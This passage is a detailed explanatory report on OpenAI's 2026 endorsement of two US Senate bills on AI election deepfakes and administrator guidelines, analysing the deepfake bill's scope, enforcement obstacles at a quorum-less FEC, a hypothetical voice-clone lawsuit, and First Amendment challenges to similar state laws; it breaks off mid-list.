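# OpenAI's 2026 endorsement of federal bills on AI deepfakes in elections

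## What OpenAI endorsed in May 2026

On 27 May 2026, OpenAI published its plan for that year's elections, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. The plan covers elections around the world, but most of its detail concerns the US midterms of 3 November. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was "excited to support" two bills then before the Senate. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213, "the deepfake bill") would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made media of candidates for federal office. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 2346, "the administrators bill") would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines on AI for the offices that run elections.

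A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, that looks or sounds authentic but shows something that did not happen. Examples include a recording of a candidate's voice saying something the candidate never said, and real footage in which software has changed the candidate's words. An obvious cartoon is not a deepfake, because nobody would take it for a record of events. The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) counts a clip as deceptive if a "reasonable person" would believe that someone said or did something they never said or did, or would get a fundamentally different impression from the clip than from the unaltered original. This test takes into account the clip's qualities and the channel in which it appears.

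### A ban and a set of guidelines

OpenAI introduced the two bills as legislation "that would advance transparency" and described each in one sentence. It said the deepfake bill "would add new prohibitions" on knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates as part of federal election activity, a term from campaign finance law. The administrators bill would require the Election Assistance Commission to issue a report with voluntary guidelines on the use and risks of AI in running elections. OpenAI added that such guidelines matter more as the most advanced models get better at cyber tasks.

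The descriptions are accurate, if a little narrow. The deepfake bill would also cover deceptive media of a candidate distributed to influence an election or raise money, whether or not the distribution counts as federal election activity. The word "transparency" fits less well. In debates about AI and elections, it usually means telling people that AI made what they are looking at. Many states have passed labelling laws of this kind, which allow AI-made political content as long as it carries a notice. Under the deepfake bill's central clause, however, a person, political committee or other entity "may not knowingly distribute" the media it covers. Adding a disclaimer would not exempt a campaign from the ban, and the bill does not require AI companies to label or watermark anything.

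The bill mentions notices only as conditions on the news media's exemptions. A broadcaster may air a deepfake in a genuine newscast if it makes clear that the clip's authenticity is in question, and a newspaper may publish one if it states that the material does not accurately represent the candidate. A prominent label might also help a defendant outside the news media, because viewers who read "made with AI" may not believe the clip, and the bill's definition excludes clips that would not fool a reasonable person. A court would have to decide whether that argument succeeds. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) describes the bill simply as one that "prohibits the distribution" of deceptive AI media. When OpenAI first endorsed the bill, in May 2024 by the date of Axios' *OpenAI endorses bill banning deceptive AI in election ads*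 (2024), it similarly wrote that the bill "would ban the distribution" of such media about federal candidates in political advertising.

The word fits the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025) better, though only modestly. The bill would require the agency to publish its guidelines and a study of how people used AI in the 2024 elections. The government would provide this information, and neither AI companies nor campaigns would have to disclose anything. One can defend OpenAI's phrase on the grounds that a ban on passing off fakes as real helps voters know what is real. Still, a reader who knew the two bills only from that phrase would probably expect a disclosure rule, and neither bill contains a general one.

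### The rest of the plan

The legislation took up an introductory line and two short entries in an announcement of well over a thousand words. OpenAI listed five aims at the top of the plan, and changing the law was not among them. It promised to give ChatGPT users reliable voting information, with live vote counts from the Associated Press in the United States and Brazil and registration and polling-place details from the nonprofit Democracy Works. It offered cyber defence tools to makers of voting systems. It described provenance tools for AI-made images, and said it would enforce its rules against using its products to interfere in elections, discourage people from voting or deceive them about where content came from. It also promised to keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral and to test them for bias. In addition to these aims, OpenAI said it would carry no political advertising during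 the campaign and would continue to forbid customers to mass-produce campaign messages with its products. When the company updated the page on 20 October, two weeks before the vote, it reported on its products and partnerships but did not mention the bills again.

The provenance tools are the part of the plan closest to transparency in the everyday sense. They are watermarks and attached metadata that show where an image came from and whether AI made it. OpenAI had described its own a week earlier in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). One layer follows C2PA, an open standard named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA attaches cryptographically signed metadata to a file, which can record what tool made it and when, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove the metadata. The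 other layer is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that sits in the image itself. It carries less information than metadata but is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI also opened a web page where anyone can check an image for either mark, and in July it extended the watermark and the check to audio. If the page finds a mark, the image almost certainly came from OpenAI's tools. If it finds none, the image may still be AI-made, because someone may have stripped the marks or used another company's model. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* pointed out that the measures cover only OpenAI's own products. An OpenAI help page also warns that the check does not confirm that content is accurate or appears in its proper context. Asking a chatbot whether something is AI-made is a poor substitute for these tools. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still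 Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, described tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, between February and August 2026, in which most of the chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

OpenAI conceded in the plan that provenance tools are not "a complete solution to election-related deception", which is the best argument for pairing them with a law. A watermark helps only if the company behind the image applies it, the platform preserves it, and the viewer thinks to check for it. It does not stop someone from making a deepfake with another model and spreading it on purpose, and the deepfake bill is aimed at people who do that.

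### How the press reported the endorsement

OpenAI gave the story to the news site Axios first. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* described the bills in one sentence, as "transparency legislation to combat deepfakes". This repeated and exaggerated OpenAI's description, since the administrators bill never mentions deepfakes and would not restrict anyone who makes or spreads them. *OpenAI partners with AP, targets cyber threats in major election integrity push*, from the technology site Techstrong, likewise referred to two "transparency bills" and said both targeted deepfakes.

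CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* did not mention the legislation. It listed five planks in the plan, which match OpenAI's five aims, and noted that some repackaged earlier announcements, including the SynthID partnership. It also quoted David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research and welcomed the plan. He praised OpenAI for accepting an obligation to give users accurate information, which concerns the product side of the plan rather than the bills.

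The fullest coverage came from Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants. Its article, *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*, opened with the legislation, describing it as a proposal for "new rules around the use of artificial intelligence in elections". It later described the deepfake bill as a ban on distribution and the administrators bill as a request for voluntary guidelines, without using OpenAI's word for either. The magazine's readers had a practical reason to care about the difference, since they make and place the advertisements that a ban would govern. The other three outlets either described a transparency measure or did not mention legislation.

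### The two agencies

Each bill would fit into the work of an existing federal agency. The deepfake bill would add a section to the Federal Election Campaign Act, the 1971 law on money and advertising in federal elections. According to *Mission and history*, published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the law proved hard to enforce without a central authority, and Congress amended it in 1974 to create the FEC after financial abuses in the 1972 presidential campaign. The FEC administers and enforces campaign finance law for the House, the Senate and the presidency. It has six seats and by law needs at least four commissioners in office to make its most important decisions.

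On the day of the endorsement, the FEC did not have the four commissioners it needs for a quorum. Its chair, Shana Broussard, had marked a year without one on 30 April 2026. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026) urged the White House and the Senate to act on two pending nominees and wrote that six commissioners would be best, "but we'll take four". Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, explained that without a quorum the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce campaign finance law, though the law stays in force and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) found that the agency was down to two members in October. It still had two on 2 December, when Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a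 Senate Vote*, reported a backlog of more than 300 cases. A committee had voted the day before to send both nominees to the full Senate. So even if Congress had passed the deepfake bill within days of OpenAI's announcement, the FEC could not have enforced it before the midterms. Candidates would have had to rely on their own lawsuits, which the bill also allows.

The administrators bill would have the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) write guidelines on AI. Congress created the EAC in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, and the commission describes its mission as helping election officials improve how they run elections. It writes voluntary guidelines for voting systems, certifies the systems, accredits the laboratories that test them, and serves as a national clearinghouse for information on election administration. The AI guidelines would fit its usual work, and state and local offices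 would not have to follow them.

### Where the bills stood, and what an endorsement commits a company to

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee in charge of its subject. Many bills go no further, because the committee does not have to take them up. If it does, it may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The Senate can then vote on the bill or pass it by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. The House must also pass it, the two chambers must agree on one text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A bill that does not become law within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

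On 27 May 2026, both bills were still in the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, is the lead sponsor of both. Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins co-sponsor the deepfake bill, and Collins also co-sponsors the administrators bill. The Senate sent the deepfake bill to the committee on 31 March 2025 and the administrators bill on 17 July 2025, so when OpenAI endorsed them, the first had waited almost fourteen months and the second more than ten. The day before OpenAI's announcement, wtfvote.us' page on the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* still listed the referral as the latest action, and so did the site's page on the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*. CongressDocket's pages on the two bills showed no later action in early June.

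An endorsement is a public statement of opinion with no legal force, so it does not oblige a company to do anything about such a delay. OpenAI could drop its support, or spend nothing on persuading senators, without breaking any rule, and it did not have to act as though the bills were already law. An endorsement can help politically, because a sponsor can tell colleagues that a leading maker of the technology does not object. Five days after the election plan appeared, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that companies building AI have a responsibility to be clear about their policy positions and "how we're advocating for them". The election plan made OpenAI's position on the bills clear but did not mention any step the company would take to help them pass, so it gave senators and voters no advocacy to check.

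## What the deepfake bill would ban and who could sue

The deepfake bill would change federal law only by adding Section 325 to the Federal Election Campaign Act. The new section defines the media it covers, bans people from distributing them, exempts satire and some news coverage, and gives candidates a right to sue. Its scope depends on a handful of phrases, several of them vague.

### Which images and recordings count

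The ban covers only images, audio and video, so it would not apply to an invented quotation in plain text, even one written by a chatbot. To be banned under the text before the U.S. Congress, a clip must appear authentic and be the product of AI "that uses machine learning", whether the AI generated the whole clip or changed part of a real one. The bill would not ban older kinds of fakery, even if they fool many voters, such as hiring an impersonator or slowing down real footage until a rival sounds drunk.

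The bill's list of AI techniques includes "natural learning processing", presumably a mistake for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The mistake probably wouldn't matter, because the list ends with a catch-all for techniques "of similar or greater complexity".

The clip must also mislead a "reasonable person", and the bill has two tests for this. One is whether a reasonable person would get a fundamentally different impression from the altered clip than from the original. If a senator says on camera, "I will never vote to cut Medicare," and a rival uses AI to remove the word "never", the altered clip meets this test, but a clip with only its lighting improved would not. Deb Fischer, a Republican senator from Nebraska, objected in July 2024 that the bill would cover advertisements made with common editing programs, according to the Congressional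 Record (2024). Many of those programs now rely on machine learning, so their output could meet the technical part of the definition, but an edit that changes nothing important would still not meet the test that compares the clip with the original.

The other test is easier to meet. It covers any clip that a reasonable person would take for an accurate record of someone's "appearance, speech, or expressive conduct" when that person did no such thing. The difference does not have to be fundamental, and the clip does not have to harm anyone. An AI-made picture of a candidate in a hard hat at a factory she never visited would qualify, even if her own campaign made it. So would a video dubbed to make a candidate who speaks no Spanish seem to give her speech in Spanish in her own voice. The bill has no exception for candidates who consent to deepfakes of themselves.

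The word "materially" might exempt these harmless cases from the ban. The bill defines "deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media", but the ban applies to "materially deceptive" media, and no clause defines "materially". A court could decide that the word adds nothing, or that the deception has to be serious enough to affect a voter's choice. The second reading would probably allow the hard-hat picture. California's law on deceptive media about candidates, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, uses the same phrase but defines it.

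A campaign that wanted certainty could ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. Under § 30108 of the U.S. Code, the agency has 60 days to answer, or 20 if a candidate asks during the last 60 days before the election. Anyone who relies on the answer in good faith is safe from the Act's penalties. But the FEC cannot issue opinions without a quorum, so it could not have issued one between May 2025 and early December 2026.

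### Paid advertising and unpaid posts

The ban joins two prohibitions in one awkward sentence, one on fakes in a certain kind of campaign communication and one on fakes of a federal candidate anywhere. It forbids knowingly distributing the media "in carrying out a Federal election activity or of a covered individual," meaning a candidate for federal office, when the purpose is to influence an election or solicit funds.

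The FEC's guidance for party committees lists four types of federal election activity, including voter registration drives and get-out-the-vote work. The deepfake bill uses only the type in section 301(20)(A)(iii) of the Act, which concerns communications about candidates. The U.S. Code's *§ 30101. Definitions* describes this type as a "public communication" that refers to a clearly identified candidate for federal office and promotes, supports, attacks or opposes a candidate for that office. The communication does not have to tell anyone how to vote, and a name, photograph or unmistakable reference is enough to identify a candidate.

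Public communications include broadcast, cable and satellite messages, newspapers, magazines, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and other "general public political advertising". The U.S. Code defines a telephone bank as more than 500 similar calls within 30 days, so 400 calls using a cloned voice would not count as one.

The statutory definition does not mention the internet, but an FEC rule does. The rule, *§ 100.26 Public communication* in the eCFR, excludes online communications unless someone pays to place or promote them on another person's website, app or advertising platform. When the FEC adopted its internet rules in 2006, it explained that the definition did not cover unpaid blogs, emails or a person's own website. So a campaign that pays a social network to run a fake video carries out federal election activity, but a volunteer who posts the same video for free does not.

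The words "or of a covered individual" close that gap for fakes of candidates, because they apply even without payment, a public communication or any link to a campaign. Read naturally, they cover an unpaid post, an email to friends, a group chat message and the 400 phone calls, provided that the sender knows what the clip is and wants to influence an election or raise money. A court could exempt unpaid posts only by giving those words almost no effect. The version before the U.S. Congress in 2023 supports this reading. It banned deceptive media "of a covered individual, or in carrying out a Federal election activity", and putting the candidate first makes clear that the two are alternatives. Americans for Prosperity's *Testimony*, a submission to a Senate committee by a conservative advocacy group opposed to the bill, also described that version as a ban on distributing unpaid media.

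The prohibition on fakes in federal election activity would apply even when the fake does not show a candidate. For example, a television advertisement attacking a Senate candidate might include an AI-made clip of a real sheriff, who is not running for office, accusing her of a crime. The ban would apply because the advertisement is a public communication that attacks a federal candidate.

Under the Act, a politician becomes a candidate after raising or spending more than $5,000, or after authorising someone else who raises or spends that much. Someone who is only considering a run has no protection. Once a politician is a candidate, the protection applies at any time. The bill's heading describes a ban on distribution "prior to election", but its text contains no time window, and a court would normally follow the text over the heading. California's law, by contrast, applied within 60 days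 of an election. Under the federal bill, a fake posted 18 months before the vote would be as unlawful as one posted the night before, although it might be harder to prove that its purpose was to influence the election.

### Knowledge and purpose

"Knowingly" might require only that people know they are distributing a clip, or it might also require them to know that the clip is an AI-made fake. The second reading is much more likely, because almost everyone who shares a video knows they are sharing it, so the word would exclude hardly anybody under the first reading. Under the second, a voter who believes a deepfake is real and passes it on would not violate the bill.

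The bill sets a higher standard than California's law for proving knowledge but a lower one for proving motive. California required "actual malice", meaning that a person knew something was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Someone who strongly suspected that something was fake and shared it without checking could meet that standard but might escape the federal ban. California also required an intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. The federal bill requires only a purpose of influencing an election or soliciting funds, which nearly all campaign material has.

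The text does not limit "soliciting funds" to political donations, so it would cover a criminal who cloned a candidate's voice to sell a worthless investment. It is also unclear whether the two purposes limit both prohibitions. In the 2023 version, commas around the second alternative made it fairly clear that they did. The current version drops those commas, so a lawyer could argue that the purposes qualify only the words about candidates. This would rarely matter, because people who pay for an advertisement attacking a candidate almost always want to influence the election.

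### News coverage, satire and parody

The broadcasters' exception also covers cable and satellite operators and streaming services, and it applies to news interviews, documentaries and live reports as well as newscasts. The notice questioning the clip's authenticity must be easy for an average viewer or listener to read or hear. The exception does not cover advertising, so a station that knowingly ran a paid attack ad containing a deepfake could not rely on it, although the station might argue that its purpose was to sell airtime, not to influence the election. Federal communications law also forbids stations to censor ads that candidates themselves buy, and the bill does not explain how a station should reconcile the two rules.

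Newspapers, magazines and online publications face a stricter condition, because their notice must state that the clip is inaccurate. A broadcaster can air a disputed clip while saying that nobody has confirmed it, but a newspaper editor with the same doubts cannot honestly print the required notice. The editor would probably not be liable anyway, because distributing a clip without knowing it is fake is not knowingly distributing a fake, and reporting on a campaign differs from trying to influence it.

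The exception for publications covers only periodicals that routinely carry news and commentary of general interest. A specialist newsletter, university researcher or private citizen who reposts a clip to warn others would need a different defence. They could argue that a clear warning stops a reasonable person from believing the clip, or that their purpose was to inform people.

The bill fully exempts satire and parody, with no notice requirement, but defines neither word. The exemption matters for jokes that some people believe, because a reasonable person would not mistake an obvious joke for a real recording, so the ban would not cover it anyway. In the July 2024 debate, Klobuchar gave the example of a video shared by Elon Musk that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. According to the Congressional Record, she called it a parody that would fall outside the ban, but worried that people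 who heard only a few sentences would think Harris had said them.

### What a candidate could ask a court to do

Under the bill, a federal candidate can sue if their voice or likeness appears in the clip or if they are its subject. Voters, opponents, parties and the sheriff in the attack advertisement cannot sue. The attacked candidate could sue if a court accepted that she was the "subject" of the sheriff's fake accusation. If a campaign deceives voters with a flattering picture of its own candidate, only that candidate, who benefits from the deception, can sue.

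A candidate could seek an injunction, which is a court order to stop distributing the clip. The bill gives these requests precedence under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which moves them up the judge's calendar but sets no deadline for a decision. A candidate could also claim damages from whoever distributed the clip, though that claim gets no precedence. General damages compensate for harm that is hard to put a dollar amount on, such as injury to reputation. Special damages cover losses the candidate can document, such as the cost of advertisements answering the fake.

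The court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. That might discourage a well-funded candidate from suing critics on weak grounds. It might also discourage a poorer candidate with a good case, since the plaintiff has to prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence". This standard requires a high probability that the claim is true, which is more than the "more likely than not" required in most civil cases but less than the certainty required for a criminal conviction.

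Putting the ban in the Federal Election Campaign Act could also complicate candidates' lawsuits. A clause of the Act that the bill would leave unchanged makes lawsuits by the FEC the "exclusive civil remedy" for enforcing it, apart from a narrow route for people whose complaints the agency has dismissed or ignored. A judge would probably treat the bill's newer, more specific provision as an exception to that clause, because otherwise the candidates' right to sue would have no effect. A defendant could still argue otherwise and ask for time to do so, a problem Congress could remove by adding one line to the bill.

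### A cloned voice ten days before the vote

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Alvarez is running for the Senate. Ten days before the election, Tom Decker posts a 40-second recording on his local politics page. In it, a clone of Alvarez's voice tells a donor that she will vote to cut Social Security. Decker captions it "Listen before you vote" and pays nothing to promote it.

Her staff find the post that evening, save a copy with the time and address, and ask the platform to remove it under its own rules. On Sunday, Alvarez signs a sworn statement that the conversation never took place. Her lawyers also need evidence that AI made the recording, because the ban doesn't cover a human impression, even if it sounds the same to voters. If Decker used a tool that adds a watermark, a check might confirm this in minutes. If he used a model that adds none, an audio analyst will have to explain what in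 the sound suggests AI made it, and Decker can respond that it was a talented mimic.

On Monday the lawyers file suit and ask for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that can last up to 14 days, which could cover election day. The judge will consider whether Alvarez is likely to win at trial, whether she faces harm that money cannot repair, and whether the order would be fair to Decker and the public. The judge will also be reluctant to restrict speech before a trial because of the First Amendment.

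Parts of Alvarez's case are easy to prove. The post was unpaid, so it is not federal election activity, but it is a fake of a federal candidate, and Decker's caption shows his purpose. Comments under the post show that people believed it. Proving what Decker knew is harder. If he told a friend that he had made the clip, and the friend comes forward, Alvarez has a strong case. If he swears that a stranger sent it to him and he thought it was real, she may lose the first hearing, because she will have had no time to obtain his messages. Her lawyers would then send him her sworn statement and the analyst's report. If he posted the clip again after reading them, he would struggle to claim he didn't know it was fake. The bill does not define "distribute", so it is unclear whether leaving the old post up would also count as distributing it.

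Suppose the judge rules in Alvarez's favor on Thursday, five days before the vote. The order requires Decker to delete the recording and not share it again. It also binds anyone who acts with him and knows about the order, but not the hundreds of strangers who have already downloaded the recording, and Alvarez would have to prove what each of them knew. After the election, she can pursue damages and add a defamation claim under state law, since the bill preserves other remedies. The 2023 version would have made every violation automatically defamatory, but the Senate committee dropped that clause in its 2024 rewrite.

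If Alvarez were running for governor, the bill would not cover the same unpaid post, because she would not be a candidate for federal office. It would cover a paid advertisement in which her cloned voice endorsed a Senate candidate, because the advertisement would promote a federal candidate, but Alvarez would have no right to sue.

If Decker had cloned the county clerk's voice to announce that polling stations had moved, the ban would not apply, because the recording would not feature, support or attack a federal candidate. Such a message could keep people from voting more directly than a false remark about Social Security could, but prosecutors would have to rely on other laws.

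A parody would lead to an argument over intent and audience. If the cloned voice said, "I have no idea what a senator does, but I love the free parking," Decker could invoke the exception for satire. Alvarez might reply that many listeners took it seriously. The bill requires Alvarez to prove a violation but doesn't make clear whether that includes proving the clip isn't satire.

An anonymous account run from abroad would be the hardest to stop. The ban also covers foreigners, so the poster would be breaking the law. But Alvarez would have to sue an unnamed defendant, get a court's permission to demand the account's records, and trace the poster through an email or network address, both of which the poster may have hidden. That could easily take more than ten days, and the bill provides no faster way to identify anonymous posters. Even if she learned the poster's name, a person with no property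 or business in the United States could ignore the court.

### What the Federal Election Commission could do

Because the ban would be part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, the FEC could enforce it under its existing powers, even if no candidate wanted to sue. The U.S. Code's *§ 30109. Enforcement* lets anyone file a sworn, notarised complaint. The agency has five days to notify the accused person, who then has 15 days to reply before the commissioners can vote on anything except dismissal. If Alvarez's campaign complained on the Monday and Decker took the full 15 days to reply, that vote would come at least a week after the election.

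Further steps would follow:

- At least four commissioners must find "reason to believe" that someone has violated the Act or is about to, which opens an investigation.
- The general counsel sets out the case in a brief, and the accused has 15 days to answer it.
- Four commissioners must find probable cause. The agency then has to seek a settlement for at least 30 days, or at least 15 if the finding comes in the 45 days before an election.
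- If that fails, four commissioners can vote to sue in federal court for a penalty or an injunction.

The minimum settlement period alone is longer than the ten days in Alvarez's case. After the election, the FEC could punish those responsible for a deepfake, but the law does not equip it to stop one that appears in the last week of a campaign.

The eCFR's *§ 111.24 Civil Penalties* set the maximum penalty in June 2026 at the greater of $24,885 or the amount of any contribution or expenditure involved. For a "knowing and willful" violation, the maximum was the greater of $53,088 or twice the amount involved. A super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, could therefore face a penalty of up to $2 million for a willful $1 million advertising campaign. Because Decker's post was free, he would face at most the fixed amounts.

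Criminal punishment also depends on spending. A knowing and wilful violation involving contributions or expenditures of at least $2,000 in a year can bring up to a year in prison, and one involving $25,000 or more can bring up to five. Someone who made a convincing fake on a home computer and posted it for free would probably stay below the $2,000 threshold, even if millions watched it. The Justice Department could prosecute without waiting for the FEC to regain its quorum.

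The FEC could take none of these steps during the 2026 campaign because it had lost its quorum at the end of April 2025. Another resignation about five months later left it with two members, both Democrats. In July 2026, CBS News reported, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, made a request about artificial intelligence to the agency, which could not make rules or bring cases at the time. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on 7 December that the Senate was expected to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and would probably confirm them. The agency had never gone so long without a quorum, and about a third of its backlog was close to the five-year time limit for seeking civil penalties.

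Confirming both nominees would give the FEC four members, two from each party. The law requires four votes at each main step, so every enforcement decision would have to be unanimous. Greenwood noted that critics have long considered the agency ineffective because its members often split along party lines. They might split again over a deepfake attacking one party's candidate.

The remedy for a stalled complaint is slow. If the FEC fails to act within 120 days, the complainant can ask a federal court in Washington to declare the delay unlawful. The court may give the agency 30 days to comply, and if the agency still does not act, the complainant can sue the accused directly. Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, sued over such a delay in 2026. The FEC told the court in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), filed that April, that it did not have enough commissioners for a quorum.

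### AI companies, platforms and the duty to "take it down"

The bill directly prohibits only the distribution of deepfakes, so making one without sharing it would not be a violation. It imposes no express duties on AI developers, who would not have to refuse requests for deepfakes of candidates, add watermarks, keep records or help a candidate find the person who made a clip.

A plaintiff would be unlikely to win by arguing that an AI company "distributes" a clip when it delivers it to the customer who asked for it. The plaintiff would have to show that the company knew the clip was a deceptive fake and supplied it to influence an election or raise money, but the company would usually have processed the request automatically. OpenAI could therefore comply with the bill without changing ChatGPT or its image tools. The ban would apply to OpenAI, as to anyone else, if the company itself posted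 a deepfake of a candidate to affect a race.

It is unclear whether the ban would bind the federal government. The Act's definition of "person" excludes federal authorities. The bill also covers any "other entity", so a candidate depicted in a fake on an official government account could argue that this phrase includes the government, but would also face the government's general immunity from lawsuits.

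Platforms' position is more complicated because they carry clips to the public. Klobuchar suggested in July 2024 that the bill would require them to act. She listed OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce among its supporters, then told the Senate that these companies want to be able to say of a deepfake that "there is a law that says we have to take it down". Of the four, only Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, ran a large social network.

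The bill has no takedown procedure, no deadline for removing a clip and no penalty for ignoring a candidate's complaint. A platform would break the ban only if it knowingly distributed a fake for one of the two forbidden purposes. A complaint from Alvarez might inform the platform that Decker's recording was false, but it would not mean the platform was distributing it to influence the Senate race. By contrast, the California Legislature's *AB 2655* (2024) would require large online platforms to block materially deceptive election content during set periods and to label certain other content as inauthentic.

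Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is a second obstacle. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Alvarez would be asking the court to do that if she sued the platform for carrying Decker's recording. Section 230 has exceptions, including one for federal criminal law, but none for civil claims about elections. Congress could create one, but the deepfake bill does not mention Section 230, and judges are slow to conclude that a new law overrides an older one without explicit language.

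Section 230 could also weaken some claims against individuals, because it protects "users" as well as services, and some courts have applied it to people who pass on material that others created. Decker could not use this defence if he made the fake recording, but someone who knowingly reposted it to hurt Alvarez might be able to, even though the bill appears to forbid the repost.

Later in the same debate, Klobuchar gave a more modest description of the bill's effect on platforms, one closer to its text. She said the bill would give them "tools" because they could point to a federal law and say that a clip was "not OK". Platforms can already remove deepfakes under their own rules, and Section 230 protects them from many lawsuits when they do so in good faith. Under the bill, a platform accused of bias for removing a fake of one party's candidate could answer by citing the federal ban, and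 a court order against the person who posted the clip would strengthen that answer. Platforms would usually still be free to leave the clip up.

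## Whether the ban would survive a First Amendment challenge

The deepfake bill would punish people for spreading falsehoods about political candidates, and the First Amendment often protects such speech even when the speaker knows it is false. No court has ruled on the bill, because Congress has not passed it, but federal judges have reviewed several similar state laws. They sided with the challengers in California, Hawaii and Montana, while Minnesota's law has survived so far on procedural grounds.

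### Why the Constitution protects some lies

Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that restrict speech because of its topic or message. The government must prove that it has a compelling aim and that the law is narrowly drawn to achieve it. If a measure that restricts less speech would work, the government has to use it instead. The deepfake bill would almost certainly face this test, because deciding whether the ban applied to a clip would require looking at whom it showed and whether the events in it happened.

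In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected an argument the government might make for the ban, that lies deserve no First Amendment protection. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law that made such claims a crime. Six of the nine justices voted to strike the law down. Four of them said that false speech is not a general exception to the First Amendment, and that the government could have exposed such lies by publishing a database of medal winners. The other two applied a more lenient test, asking whether the law harmed speech more than its benefits justified. They still thought the law was too broad, and warned that prosecuting political lies is especially dangerous because a prosecution could swing an election.

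The law can punish defamation and fraud, which are also lies, because they typically cause a specific harm. Someone suing for defamation must show that a false statement of fact injured their reputation, and a politician must also show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and lost something. The deepfake bill does not require proof of harm, so a candidate could get an injunction against a fake that made nobody think less of her.

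Some deepfakes would already be defamatory under existing law, such as a cloned voice confessing to taking bribes. A cloned voice promising to cut Social Security is a harder case. Some politicians hold that position, so attributing it to a candidate may not damage her reputation in the legal sense, even if it loses her thousands of votes. The bill would add the most to existing law in cases like this, where it is also most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

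Defenders of the bill could compare deepfakes to impersonation, since someone who clones a candidate's voice is using her identity as well as lying about her. Several justices in *Alvarez* accepted that the government may punish people who pose as public officials. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, made a similar comparison in support of California's law, but conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly" than impersonation rules.

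### Fischer's objections and the sponsors' reply

Deb Fischer, then the senior Republican on the Senate Rules Committee, argued against the bill on free-speech grounds twice in 2024. At the committee's May meeting, Feiner reported for The Verge, Fischer called this bill and a companion bill on disclaimers "over-inclusive" and said they covered speech "that goes beyond deepfakes". She also said that the deepfake bill would restrict unpaid political speech, which she called unprecedented in 50 years of federal campaign finance law, and that state legislatures were a better place for such rules. On the Senate floor in July, according to the Congressional Record, she made the complaint about common editing programs and said the bill's vague terms would "inevitably chill" protected speech.

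Her point about unpaid speech is well founded. Federal campaign finance law mainly regulates money, and courts have often upheld its limits because large contributions can corrupt politicians. That reasoning does not help the government defend a ban on a volunteer's free post. The Act already forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for a rival's campaign, but that rule covers far fewer people than the ban would.

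The complaint about vagueness also has some merit, because the ban doesn't define "materially". The complaint about editing software is weaker, because the ban wouldn't cover harmless edits. But while Klobuchar told the Senate that the disclaimer bill expressly excluded cosmetic adjustments, color editing and cropping, the deepfake bill has no such list. An editor would have to rely on a judge's view of what misleads a reasonable person.

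Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill together to survive in court. She pointed to the exceptions for satire and news and said the ban was for "the worst of the worst". It would protect only federal candidates, not every politician or public issue. She also cited the support of Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican who she said would not back anything radical. A court would give Hawley's support no weight, but the exceptions and the limit to federal candidates do distinguish the bill from the state laws that judges have struck down.

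### California: *Kohls v. Bonta*

The leading case began with the Harris parody that Klobuchar had discussed in the Senate. Its maker, Christopher Kohls, posts political satire under the name "Mr Reagan". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September 2024 signed two bills on election deepfakes. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), that it sued within minutes. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the social network X later brought their own challenges.

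One of the laws, AB 2839, let people sue over deceptive election media, and the other, AB 2655, put duties on large platforms. AB 2839 went further than California's older law on deceptive media, which Kohls did not challenge.

Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 provisionally in October 2024, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as the Associated Press (2024) reported. His final ruling came in August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The state had shown him real examples, including the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage voting. But he found that the law failed the rest of the test, for several reasons:

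- It favored one viewpoint. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election's outcome, but left flattering or reassuring fakes alone.
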